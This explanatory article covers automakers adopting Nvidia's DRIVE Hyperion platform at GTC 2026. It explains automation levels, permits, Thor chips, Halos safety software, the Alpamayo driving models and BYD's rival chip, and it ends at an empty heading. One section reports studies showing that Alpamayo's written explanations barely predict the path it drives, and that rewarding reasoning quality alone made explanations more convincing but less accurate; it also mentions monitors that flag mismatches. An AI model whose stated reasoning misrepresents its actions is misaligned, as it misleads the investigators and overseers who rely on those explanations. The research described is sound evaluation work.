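# Automakers and mobility firms adopting Nvidia DRIVE Hyperion at GTC 2026

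## The March 2026 announcements and what "Level 4-ready" means

Nvidia DRIVE Hyperion is a reference architecture for self-driving vehicles. It covers the in-vehicle computers, sensors, networking and safety systems, and other companies adapt it for their own vehicles. Nvidia makes the chip at the centre of the design, DRIVE AGX Thor, and also offers driving software to run on it. On 16 March 2026, at its GTC conference in San Jose, California, Nvidia announced that BYD and Geely of China and Isuzu and Nissan of Japan had adopted the platform for Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves within a defined area and set of conditions without needing a human to take over. On the same day, Nvidia announced a wider partnership with Hyundai and Kia of South Korea. It also listed the ride-hailing companies Bolt, Grab and Lyft, and the Japanese self-driving developer TIER IV, among the platform's users.

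How much this amounts to depends partly on two phrases, "Level 4" and Nvidia's own "Level 4-ready", which sound alike and mean different things.

### The levels of driving automation

The level numbers come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an engineering association, prepared with the International Organization for Standardization. It sorts driving features by how they divide the work between the person and the machine.

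| Level | Who does what | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person does all the driving. | A car whose only aid is automatic emergency braking, which steps in for a moment |
| 1 | The car controls either its steering or its speed, and the person does the rest. | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The car steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road throughout. | Highway assistance that holds the lane and the gap to the car in front |
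| 3 | The car drives itself in set conditions, and a human must take over when asked. | A feature that drives in stop-and-go freeway traffic |
| 4 | The vehicle drives itself within a defined area and set of conditions, and needs no human to take over there. | A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel |
| 5 | The vehicle drives itself anywhere a typical driver could. | None so far; it would be a car that accepts any destination |

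A Level 2 feature requires the driver to pay attention, while a Level 3 feature does not. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." Levels 3 and 4 differ in who must handle problems. Suppose a car is driving itself on a freeway that is about to end, and the person in the driver's seat has fallen asleep. At Level 3, that person has failed in their role, because the design relies on them to respond. A Level 4 car must handle the situation without them, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on its hazard lights. People may still help a Level 4 car remotely, but if the car sometimes needs a remote person to take over when it fails, SAE International classes the feature as Level 3.

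A robotaxi service in Las Vegas is a current example of Level 4 driving. Broderick (2026), in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, reported on 2 December that Uber customers there can now ride in driverless cars from Motional, which Hyundai majority-owns.

Under the SAE scheme, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on what it designed the feature to do. SAE International holds that no test or set of tests could conclusively verify the level. A prototype that its maker intends for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to brake. A company can run a "Level 4 programme" for years without ever operating a car with the driver's seat empty.

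Second, a level means little without a description of where the vehicle can drive. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, since nothing can wander into their path. A Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather may be much harder to build. SAE International therefore asks that any accurate description of a feature include both its level and its operating conditions.

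### What "Level 4-ready" covers

SAE International has no category called "Level 4-ready". Its levels apply to hardware and software that together can do the driving, and it warns against qualified or fractional levels, such as 2.5, because they make it unclear who is responsible for what.

Nvidia uses "Level 4-ready" to describe a vehicle whose computers and sensors could support Level 4 driving. The phrase was in use some months before the March announcements. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA partners with Uber to deploy AVs starting in 2027* (2025) includes Nvidia's description of Hyperion 10, the version of that time, as a computer and sensor architecture with which automakers can build "level 4-ready, software-defined vehicles". A Level 4-ready vehicle does not yet drive itself and may never do so. The same equipment can run a Level 2 feature, which requires the driver to watch the road, so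 an owner could have to do that on every trip for the life of the car.

Use of the phrase has since become looser. In a June 2026 NVIDIA release, Tareq Amin, head of the Saudi AI company HUMAIN, spoke of "level 4-ready transportation in Saudi Arabia", which doesn't refer to any particular vehicle.

### Four roles in a robotaxi service

If the hardware can come without the driving software, different companies can supply them. A robotaxi service usually needs a vehicle, a computer with sensors, driving software, and a network for finding passengers. The separation between these parts is unusually clear in the robotaxi that Uber is preparing for the San Francisco Bay Area.

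The American electric carmaker Lucid builds the vehicle, an SUV called the Gravity. The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* reports that cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed driving software from Nuro, a Californian developer, and that this software runs on Nvidia's Thor computer. PYMNTS's *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Plan Robotaxi Launch* identifies Thor as part of DRIVE Hyperion, so the car uses Nvidia's platform but Nuro's driving software. Uber supplies the app and the riders.

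Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA Advances Frontier of Level 4 Autonomous Driving* reports that Nvidia has opened Hyperion to driving software from Avride, May Mobility, Momenta, Nuro, Pony.ai, Wayve and WeRide. An automaker can buy Nvidia's computer and pick someone else's software, or take both from Nvidia. "Adopting" Hyperion can therefore mean different things, depending on what the company contributes and who writes the driving software. A ride-hailing network such as Lyft can adopt the platform by putting another company's Hyperion cars on its app, without building or programming anything.

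### Capable of driving, and allowed to

A car with all the hardware and software for Level 4 still needs permission to operate without a human. In the United States, the states hold much of the power to grant it. California's procedure is a useful example because several of the companies in the March announcements have tested there.

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver on board, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each test phase (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

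Few companies in California get past the first stage, a permit to test with a driver. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a June 2026 briefing for legislators, reports that 36 companies held that permit and six had received permits to test without a driver. It names Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, as the only one with a deployment permit, although another passage puts the number of holders at "one or two". Nvidia, Nissan and Motional were all at the first stage in March 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025).

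The Lucid Gravity shows how long the approval process takes. Nuro began testing it on public roads with a safety driver in December 2025, and in April 2026 received a DMV permit to test without one. The permit covers only Santa Clara and San Mateo counties and speeds up to 45 miles per hour, Electrek reported. In May the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, gave Nuro a second permit to carry passengers in test vehicles with a safety driver present. Even with both permits, Nuro could not charge for rides or carry passengers without a safety driver.

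Driverless testing began in November, as Maxwell reported on the 24th in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (2026). Employees will ride first, and the partners expect to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). They had originally aimed for 2026, PYMNTS noted. The version of the car they unveiled in January 2026 already had its Thor computer, so the hardware was in place well before they had permission to use it without a driver.

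### The two press releases

Nvidia made the March announcements in two releases, one covering the four automakers, the ride-hailing companies and TIER IV (NVIDIA, 2026) and one covering Hyundai, Kia and Motional (NVIDIA, 2026). The table gives the wording from the main text of each release, which is more specific than the summary at the top.

| Company | Role | Nvidia's wording |
|---|---|---|
| BYD, Geely | Vehicle makers | "are developing" Level 4 programmes on Hyperion's computers and sensors |
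| Nissan | Vehicle maker, with driving software from the British company Wayve | The same |
| Isuzu | Vehicle maker | "collaborating" with TIER IV on a Level 4 bus that uses the Thor chip |
| TIER IV | Driving-software maker | "collaborating" with Isuzu on that bus |
| Bolt, Grab, Lyft | Ride-hailing networks | "leveraging" Hyperion to speed up their self-driving projects |
| Hyundai, Kia | Vehicle makers | Their group "plans to integrate" Nvidia technology for Level 2 and above in some vehicles |
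| Motional | Driving-software maker | Nvidia "will also explore" a wider collaboration |

The first release describes the four automakers' plans in three inconsistent ways. In the headline, they adopt Hyperion "for Level 4 Vehicles". In the summary, they "are building level 4-ready vehicles", which implies that hardware is under construction now. In the main text, BYD, Geely and Nissan "are developing" programmes, which can end without producing a vehicle for sale. The last wording is the safest to rely on because it claims the least. Nvidia did not name a model, production volume, launch date or area of self-driving operation for any of the four.

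Isuzu's link to Hyperion is weaker still. Nvidia lists it among the automakers adopting the platform, both in the summary and at the start of the main text, but in describing Isuzu's project, it mentions only the Thor chip, which it calls "part of" Hyperion. Isuzu could use the chip without adopting the rest of the design.

Nvidia's release describes TIER IV inconsistently. The summary groups it with Bolt, Grab and Lyft as companies that "are scaling global robotaxi development", but the body lists it only as Isuzu's partner on buses, not among the ride-hailing companies. A bus on a fixed route is a different product from a taxi that goes where the passenger asks, and the more detailed body is the better guide to what TIER IV was doing.

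Nvidia's announcement describes Bolt, Grab and Lyft as "leveraging" Hyperion, which commits them to very little. Ride-hailing networks do not install computers in cars, so they can use Hyperion only through vehicles that other companies build. Nvidia did not identify those vehicles, their makers or their driving software.

The Hyundai release is worded more cautiously than the other. The phrase "plans to integrate" places the work in the future, and Nvidia did not name the "select" vehicles involved. The level of automation is also unclear. Nvidia wrote "level 2+" in the summary, an industry label for more capable driver assistance that still requires a human to watch the road, but "level 2 and above" in the main text, which could include Level 3. The passage on Level 4 concerns Motional's robotaxis, and in it Nvidia committed only to "explore" more cooperation. Nvidia also wrote that the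 collaboration would let Hyundai develop a system "scalable from level 2 to level 4", but this describes a range the system might cover and gives no date for reaching Level 4.

Uber's plan was the most definite. Cars that run entirely on Nvidia's driving software are due to launch in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles in the first half of 2027 and to reach 28 cities by 2028. Uber said that in each city the partners will first use the cars to collect data, then launch with human operators, and then go driverless. Because the first two markets are in California, the fleet must complete both of the state's test phases before anyone can apply to deploy it commercially.

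Both releases end with the same legal text, in which Nvidia states that many of the products and features "remain in various stages" and that it will offer them "on a when-and-if-available basis". Its statements are not "a commitment, promise, or legal obligation", and the timing of any feature is at Nvidia's sole discretion. Nvidia also includes its expectations about partners among the forward-looking statements that may turn out wrong. American listed companies routinely attach such language, so it is no sign that Nvidia doubted these particular plans. The four automakers made no promises in the first release either, and the only executive quoted there was Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang.

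## What DRIVE Hyperion contains

Suppose a car that uses DRIVE Hyperion is driving itself along a city street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when it comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane. With Nvidia's own driving software, getting around the van takes five steps:

1. **Sensor data.** Cameras, radars, lidar and ultrasonic sensors send their readings to the car's computer.
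2. **Computation.** Software on the two Thor chips works out what is on the road and how it is moving.
3. **Planned path.** A learned driving model proposes where the car should be over the next six seconds or so, for instance slightly to the left and then back again.
4. **Safety check.** Separate software, which follows fixed rules, watches for an imminent collision and can brake.
5. **Steering.** The car's steering, brakes and motor carry out the plan, and the cycle starts again.

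If the cycle repeats ten times a second, the car moves one metre between plans. Hyperion supplies the sensors, the computer and the safety software, and the carmaker supplies the steering and brakes.

### The sensors, and why they overlap

The full set in NVIDIA's *High-Performance In-Vehicle Computing for Autonomous Vehicles* has 36 sensors that look outward, plus a microphone array.

| Sensor | Number | What it adds | Where it is weak |
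|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14 | Colour and fine detail, such as traffic lights, signs and lane markings | Glare, darkness and dirt; it has to estimate distance |
| Radar | 9 | Direct measurement of distance and speed, even in fog and rain | A coarse picture, with little sense of shape |
| Lidar | 1 | Precise three-dimensional shape, by day or night | Heavy rain, fog and snow; it cannot tell a red light from a green one |
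| Ultrasonic | 12 | Detection of objects within a few metres, for parking and pulling over | Very short range |

In the example, a camera detects the van's hazard lights, radar confirms that the van is not moving, and lidar measures the gap beside it. The ultrasonic sensors are of little use until the car pulls up to a kerb.

A driver-assistance system can use less equipment because the driver is its backup. At Level 4, every vital part needs a backup that can bring the car safely to a stop. A different kind of sensor is often a better backup than a second copy of the same one. For example, low sun can blind several cameras at once but does not affect radar. Hyperion has only one lidar, so if it fails, the car must rely on its cameras and radars. If one Thor chip fails, the other has to keep the car under control.

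A Level 4 car also needs backup steering, brakes and electrical power, which Nvidia's parts list does not include. A car with every item on the list but only one steering motor would still be unfit for Level 4.

A car built on Hyperion may not have the full set of hardware either. NVIDIA's current product page describes the platform as having "configurable compute and sensors", which lets a carmaker leave some out. NVIDIA also promises there that the hardware stays the same from Level 2 through Level 4, and that software updates unlock the higher levels. That can only be true of a car that left the factory with all the hardware Level 4 requires.

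### Why Thor has several speeds

Nvidia rates Thor at more than 1,000 TOPS (trillions of operations per second) at 8-bit precision and 2,000 at 4-bit. Some carmakers quote about 700 TOPS for what looks like the same chip, but all three figures can be right.

The 1,000 and 2,000 figures differ because they assume different numerical precision. A neural network mostly works by multiplying stored numbers. An 8-bit number can take 256 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so 4-bit numbers need half the memory and the chip can process twice as many per second. But they are rounded more coarsely. On an evenly spaced scale from −1 to 1, a stored value of 0.37 becomes about 0.373 at 8 bits and 0.333 at 4 bits. Many networks still work well with this rounding, but engineers have to test whether a given driving model does.

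Precision cannot explain the 700, which is neither half nor double 1,000. That figure belongs to a slower version of the chip, which Chinese carmakers usually call Thor-U, and it refers to 8-bit operations. Combining version, precision and number of chips gives a wide range of totals:

| Chips in the car | TOPS at 8-bit | TOPS at 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| One slower Thor | 700 | about 1,400 |
| Two slower Thors | 1,400 | about 2,800 |
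| One full-speed Thor | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Two full-speed Thors | 2,000 | 4,000 |

A car advertised at 2,800 TOPS may therefore have a slower computer than one advertised at 2,000. Nvidia rates Orin, the previous chip, which many new cars still use, at up to 254 TOPS, about a quarter of Thor's 8-bit figure.

### Halos OS and what its certificate covers

Halos OS is the safety software that runs on these chips. NVIDIA divides the part inside the vehicle into three layers.

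**Halos Core** is the operating system, the next generation of Nvidia's DriveOS. It includes a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated parts so that, for example, a crash in the entertainment system cannot affect the brakes.

**Halos SDK** sits above it and connects the driving software to the rest of the car. It translates each sensor's output into a common format, so a carmaker can change its radar supplier without rewriting the driving software. It also makes sure urgent tasks run on time, handles errors and records what happened.

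**Halos Applications** contains the rule-based safety functions, including automatic emergency braking, collision warning and blind-spot monitoring. A learned driving model can run alongside them.

A fourth part, Halos Infra, stays in the data centre, where developers use it for training and simulation.

Nvidia's strongest safety claim is that Halos Core complies with ASIL D. Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) run from A to D and are part of ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. Engineers set the level according to how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily a driver could keep control. Steering failure at motorway speed is high-risk on all three counts, so it requires D, the strictest level. According to Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page on its driving models,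 the German inspection company TÜV SÜD certified DriveOS, on which Halos Core builds.

The standard covers malfunctions. If a memory fault corrupts a steering command, an ASIL D system should catch the error or fail safely. If the electronics work perfectly but the driving model wrongly classifies the gap beside the van as wide enough, nothing has malfunctioned, so the certificate does not apply. Extending it to such errors would be hard. Engineers can check ordinary safety software piece by piece against a written specification, but a driving model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and no specification defines what each should be. Separate standards address these errors, including ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles.

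To address this, Nvidia pairs a learned driving system with a conventional safety system under the Halos name, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. This protects against some mistakes better than others. Emergency braking can stop the car from hitting the van, but it can't find a way around the van, and stopping in moving traffic is sometimes dangerous.

A Level 4 developer therefore needs evidence about the whole car, and Nvidia has started selling help with that too. In October 2026 it introduced Halos SAFE, which links simulation, tests on the real computer, road tests and monitoring of cars in service. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026) that Halos SAFE is meant to produce evidence that developers can trace to specific scenarios and measurements. Another German inspection company, TÜV Rheinland, is working with Nvidia on the evaluation process.

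Nvidia also runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which checks how partners' products work with its platform. ANAB, an American accreditation body, has accredited the lab, according to NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2026). Ten companies joined in March 2026, including the lidar makers Hesai and AEye, the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving truck developers Gatik and PlusAI. Joining does not mean a company has passed an inspection, and Nvidia both runs the inspections and sells the platform.

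### How Alpamayo 1.5 plans a path

Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of driving models, handles the planning step. These are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in images and output text and movement. Nvidia announced version 1.5 in March 2026, together with the automakers' plans. This version takes in video, the car's recent motion, route guidance ("turn left at the junction") and free text, which developers can use to set limits on how the car drives.

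The published Alpamayo models take video from four cameras by default, with four frames from each covering the last 0.4 seconds. They do not take radar or lidar input, so only other parts of the software can use those sensors.

The model has two parts. The larger part, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), reads all the inputs and writes a short explanation linking a decision to its cause, which Nvidia calls a chain of causation. For example, it might write, "Nudge left because a stopped van blocks the right side of the lane." The smaller part, called the action expert, has about 2 billion parameters and then produces the path.

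*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how each layer of the action expert draws on everything the larger part of the model has stored about the scene, including the images. The path can therefore depend on the written reasoning, on the images directly, or on both.

The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them into a plan, a technique called flow matching. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia's research paper on the first version of the model, gives the details. In training, Nvidia takes the controls *a* that a human driver actually used and mixes them with random noise *ε*:

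aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the human's driving. The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the driving. On the road there is no human example to copy, so the model starts with noise and takes a small step in the predicted direction, usually five or ten times. Different starting noise can lead to different plans, such as passing the van or waiting behind it.

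The result is 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature (how tightly the car turns), which a standard formula converts into positions. At a steady 10 metres per second, a curvature of 0.02 per metre (a circle with a 50-metre radius) turns the car by 0.02 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.02 radians, or about one degree, in each step. Planning this way prevents the model from proposing a path that no car could follow, such as a sudden jump sideways.

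### What the research paper found

Nvidia renamed Alpamayo-R1 "Alpamayo 1" in January 2026. Its researchers trained and tested the model with 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and prepared 700,000 video segments with written reasoning.

They had found three faults in earlier collections of this kind. Some explanations were vague ("be cautious"), some mentioned irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and some cited events that had not happened yet when the driver acted. Their labellers first watch only the two seconds before a decision and note what could have influenced it. They then watch the next six seconds, choose what the driver did from a fixed list, and write a sentence linking that action to its cause. People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of the labels, and AI models such as GPT-5 produced the rest. Nobody asked the drivers why they acted, so every label is an observer's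 guess.

Training had three stages. The model learned to output paths, then to imitate the labelled explanations along with the paths, and finally to improve through reinforcement learning, in which it makes several attempts and training favours those that score best. The researchers tried different scoring schemes on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Quality of reasoning (0 to 5) | Reasoning agrees with path (0 to 1) | Average path error | Close encounters |
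|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus a reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus a reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus a reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the reasoning made the explanations more convincing but less accurate about what the car was about to do. Fixing this required a separate reward for agreement between the explanations and the car's actions.

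The paper's main claim is that reasoning improves driving. On difficult scenes, the model's error was 0.868 metres, about 12% lower than the 0.994 metres for a version that produced paths without reasoning. This measure is generous because the model proposes six paths and only the one closest to the human driver's counts, whereas a real car has to commit to one.

Comparing paths with a recording also cannot show what would have happened next, so Nvidia tested the model in AlpaSim, its driving simulator. AlpaSim gets its scenery from NuRec, software that rebuilds real streets in 3D from recorded drives. When the simulated car leaves the recorded route, NuRec draws what the car's cameras would see from the new position. Companies that make testing tools for carmakers, including dSPACE and Foretellix, have added NuRec to their products.

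In 75 difficult simulated scenes, reasoning cut the share in which the car left the road from 17% to 11%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which the abstract presents as a 25% reduction. The margins of error on those two figures were 3 and 2 percentage points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The average distance between failures that were the car's fault barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres. The other traffic replayed its recorded movements and could not react to the simulated car. The evidence that reasoning helps a car stay on the road is fairly good, but these results do not show that it helps the car avoid other road users.

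Nvidia also reported that the model takes 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, just under the usual limit of 100. It measured this on an RTX 6000 Pro workstation graphics card, not on Thor. Writing the reasoning took 70 of the 99 milliseconds, and the version without reasoning took 29. In road tests, a car running the model drove through city traffic without human intervention, but Nvidia gave no distance or number of trips.

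### Alpamayo 2 Super and Alpamayo 2 Edge

Two models followed, one larger and one smaller. NVIDIA (2026) announced the larger, Alpamayo 2 Super, in June with 32 billion parameters. Nvidia later corrected this to 34 billion because the first figure had left out the action expert. The model is more than three times as large as Alpamayo 1.5 and can use up to seven cameras, which together cover the car's full surroundings. It can also answer questions about a scene, draw boxes around the objects it mentions and write reasoning labels for new video.

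Its driving improved less than its size might suggest, judging by the scores that NVIDIA published:

| Test | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Path error on difficult scenes, best of six (lower is better) | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| Nvidia's driving-reasoning test | 0.414 | 0.433 |
| LingoQA, questions about driving scenes | 74.2 | 79.2 |
| AlpaSim score in 913 simulated scenes | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

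The path error fell by half a centimetre. The simulation score rose, although the margins of error overlap. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on the reasoning test, higher than either driving model. The new model improved most clearly at understanding and describing scenes.

Those skills suit its intended purpose of training smaller models. In Nvidia's test with seven cameras, Alpamayo 2 Super needed about 76 gigabytes of memory, more than the 64 available on a Thor computer. Developers are meant to run it in a data centre and train a compact "student" model to reproduce its outputs, a process called distillation. The student then runs in the car. In August 2026, Nvidia described all the Alpamayo models it had published as cloud models of this kind.

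Alpamayo 2 Edge, from October 2026, is meant to run in the car itself. 凤凰网 reported that it has 2 billion parameters and that Nvidia designed it to run ten times a second on Thor. That rate allows 100 milliseconds for each plan, about what the first Alpamayo needed on a workstation card. The rate is a design target, and the report included no results for how well the model drives.

### Does the written reasoning explain the path?

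Nvidia says on its Hyperion product page that the reasoning "makes each decision transparent and auditable". An investigator could then read why a car swerved, but only if the car's path follows from the reasoning. Outside researchers have tested whether it does.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed Alpamayo 1.5's explanation while keeping the video the same. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and let the action expert continue from there. To control for wording, they subtracted the shift caused by a harmless rephrasing. Reversing the decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres. Blanking out the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, about five times as far. Deleting the explanation moved it only 0.005 metres more than rephrasing did.

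So a false explanation can make the car leave its path, but the model hardly needs an explanation to choose a path. This fits the design, which gives the action expert direct access to the images.

The researchers also checked whether the car's path matched the model's stated direction. Alpamayo 1.5 gave a direction of left or right in 155 scenes, and its path ended on that side in 71 of them, slightly less often than chance. For AutoVLA, a different driving model tested on another set of scenes, the two matched in 187 of 202. The test is rough because a car that nudges left on a road that bends right will still end up to the right, which may explain some of Alpamayo's 84 mismatches. Even so, the typical end points of its "left" and "right" paths differed by only a centimetre, so the stated direction was almost no help in predicting where the car would go.

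A tighter link between the explanation and the path would not necessarily make the car safer. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than half of one driving model's explanations matched the scene in front of it. If the path followed such explanations faithfully, the car would act on the errors. The paper proposes a control that adjusts how strongly the reasoning influences the path. Another approach is a monitor that compares the explanation with the path while the car is driving and raises an alarm when they disagree. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) provides 150 explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 for testing such monitors.

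Good answers about a scene do not guarantee good driving either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, but correct answers and accurate paths were not statistically linked across the models.

Nvidia's promise is therefore too strong for the models researchers have examined. The written reasoning can help engineers find faults, but an investigator should not treat it as a record of why the car acted. Alpamayo 2 Edge and the distilled models that carmakers put in their cars will need separate tests.

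### Hyperion without Nvidia's driving software

A company can avoid these questions about Alpamayo by using Hyperion with driving software from a company other than Nvidia, as Nuro does in the Lucid robotaxi and Nissan plans to do with Wayve. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced two more such projects, both with software from the self-driving developer Autobrains. The Vietnamese carmaker VinFast wants to build Level 4 vehicles for Southeast Asia, and Uber plans a robotaxi programme in Munich. Volkswagen's commercial-vehicle division has put Hyperion in its self-driving ID. Buzz van so that it can work with different driving systems.

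Nvidia's hardware page lists the company's driving software as part of Hyperion. A buyer who declines that software still depends on Nvidia for the chips and the underlying safety software.

Nvidia has used two names for the complete driving software it offers for Hyperion. It called the software DRIVE AV in its March and June 2026 announcements. By October, when Volvo Cars and Bolt chose it, the name was Alpamayo Stack, and the current Hyperion page uses that name where older pages have DRIVE AV. Alpamayo Stack appears to be the newer name, but Nvidia's announcements do not make clear how much of the software changed with it.

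"Alpamayo" on its own refers to the family of models that anyone can download and adapt. Downloads had passed 600,000 by August 2026, but Marco Pavone, who directs Nvidia's research on self-driving vehicles, has warned against counting them as use in production cars. As of that August, Nvidia expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models in late 2026 or early 2027.

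## BYD and its own driving chip

BYD is the world's largest maker of electric cars, but Nvidia's release of 16 March covers its Level 4 programme in only one sentence, which also covers Geely and Nissan. Nvidia did not name a supplier for BYD's driving software, which could come from Nvidia, BYD itself or a third company.

BYD does not appear to have named a model, production volume or launch date for a Hyperion vehicle. TechNode (2026), a site that covers Chinese technology, reported the programme the next day with Nvidia's announcement as its only source. Ten weeks later, BYD launched a chip that competes with Nvidia's.

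### Nvidia's chips in God's Eye

BYD was already an Nvidia customer. In February 2025 it launched God's Eye, a family of driver-assistance systems for its Yangwang, Denza and BYD brands. The top version, for the luxury brand Yangwang, used two Nvidia Orin chips, and the middle version used one. The basic version, for ordinary BYD models, used a slower Orin or a chip from Horizon Robotics, a Chinese supplier.

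BYD also buys driving software from other companies. According to *自研芯片璇玑A3计划2027年首搭腾势量产新车？* (李, 2026), it set up a joint venture with the developer Momenta in 2021 and agreed with Huawei in 2024 to develop a system for its Fangchengbao brand. So BYD has long used different suppliers for different brands.

God's Eye matters to Nvidia because of its scale. The Next Web's *BYD has built China’s first 4nm driving chip* reports that BYD has more than 3.15 million cars with driver-assistance hardware on the road, which together record about 200 million kilometres of driving a day. BYD trains its software on this data. At this scale, any fault also affects many drivers. Owners have complained of unintended acceleration, erratic lane changes and steering that nearly took them into oncoming traffic.

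In May 2026 BYD began offering an upgraded God's Eye, with city navigation, for 12,000 yuan (about $1,770) on every model it sells in China. It also promised to cover, for one year, the damage from accidents that happen while the system is engaged. The driver must still watch the road, so God's Eye remains a Level 2 system.

### The Xuanji A3

BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, unveiled the Xuanji A3 driving chip on 28 May 2026. BYD designed it for a 4-nanometre process, a recent manufacturing generation that fits more circuitry into the same area, and rates it at about 700 TOPS. TechNode reported that three chips together deliver more than 2,100 TOPS and that BYD says the chip supports Level 3 and Level 4 driving. That claim of support has the same limits as Nvidia's "Level 4-ready" label.

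The A3's rated performance is close to Thor's. If BYD's rating assumes 8-bit precision, one A3 matches the slower version of Thor, and three have slightly more computing power than the two full-speed Thors in a complete Hyperion car. BYD says the A3 uses about 20% less power than comparable chips for the same amount of computing.

Ratings like these are peak speeds. A chip reaches its peak only when memory delivers data fast enough and the software keeps every part of the chip busy, so the share of the peak that a car actually uses matters as much. *Smart-driving chips* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto says its own M100 chip uses 82% of its 1,280 TOPS, which would be about 1,050 TOPS. BYD says that tuning its algorithms to the A3 raised the chip's utilisation by 100%. If so, utilisation doubled from 50% or less, but the speed the A3 reaches in use can't be calculated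 without the exact starting figure.

Yuan Chengyin, secretary-general of a Chinese alliance for automotive chips, gave the A3 six out of ten in an interview in 虎嗅's *比亚迪发布自研4纳米智驾芯片璇玑A3，算力700TOPS* (2026). He considers its manufacturing process more advanced than Orin's and no worse than Thor's. He thinks the amount of effective computing the chip delivers is what matters. BYD had built the chip and checked its specifications, but it was not yet in large-scale use in cars.

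BYD began designing chips in 2002, after failing to buy a foreign chipmaker. Its 566 earlier automotive chips mostly managed power and controlled motors and batteries, so the A3 is a new kind of product for the company. Wang said at the launch that BYD could supply every chip in a smart car. BYD designs the A3, but according to Caixin's *BYD Unveils First In-House Autonomous Driving Chip* (2026), an overseas foundry manufactures it. The chip therefore makes BYD less dependent on Nvidia, but the company still relies on foreign suppliers.

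### In mass production, but in which car?

Wang also said on 28 May that the A3 was already in mass production, but he did not say which car would use it or when. A month later the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that the first would be a new Denza model in 2027. DoNews' *消息称比亚迪自研智驾芯片预计 2027 年首搭量产车型* (2026), a summary of that report, cites an employee of another company that designs driving chips to explain the gap. The employee said a chip usually takes at least another year to reach a car after its finished design first goes to the factory, because engineers have to validate the chip, its software and the vehicle in turn. BYD did not answer questions from 李's newspaper about the report.

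In September BYD told investors that mass production of the chip had begun but that fitting it in cars still required validation and adaptation, according to 金融界's *比亚迪(002594.SZ)：璇玑A3芯片已开启规模化量产* (2026). BYD gave no car model or date. Its statement largely resolved the conflict, since Wang had been talking about producing the chip and LatePost about putting it in cars.

The plan then seems to have moved forward. By late October, the Yangwang Dingyao, a luxury saloon, was due to be the first car with the A3, according to 中金在线's *水晶大灯十分惹眼 仰望鼎曜车头预告图发布 首搭璇玑A3智驾芯片* (2026). Yangwang showed the car in Abu Dhabi on 7 November under its overseas name, Altior (TechNode's *BYD unveils Yangwang Altior luxury sedan, with top trim priced over $300,000*, 2026), and planned its Chinese premiere for the Guangzhou motor show on 27 November. At about two million yuan, the car will sell in small numbers, so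 the 2027 Denza could still be the first to use the A3 in volume. Neither premiere shows that any customer has the chip yet.

### Level 3 at 120 km/h

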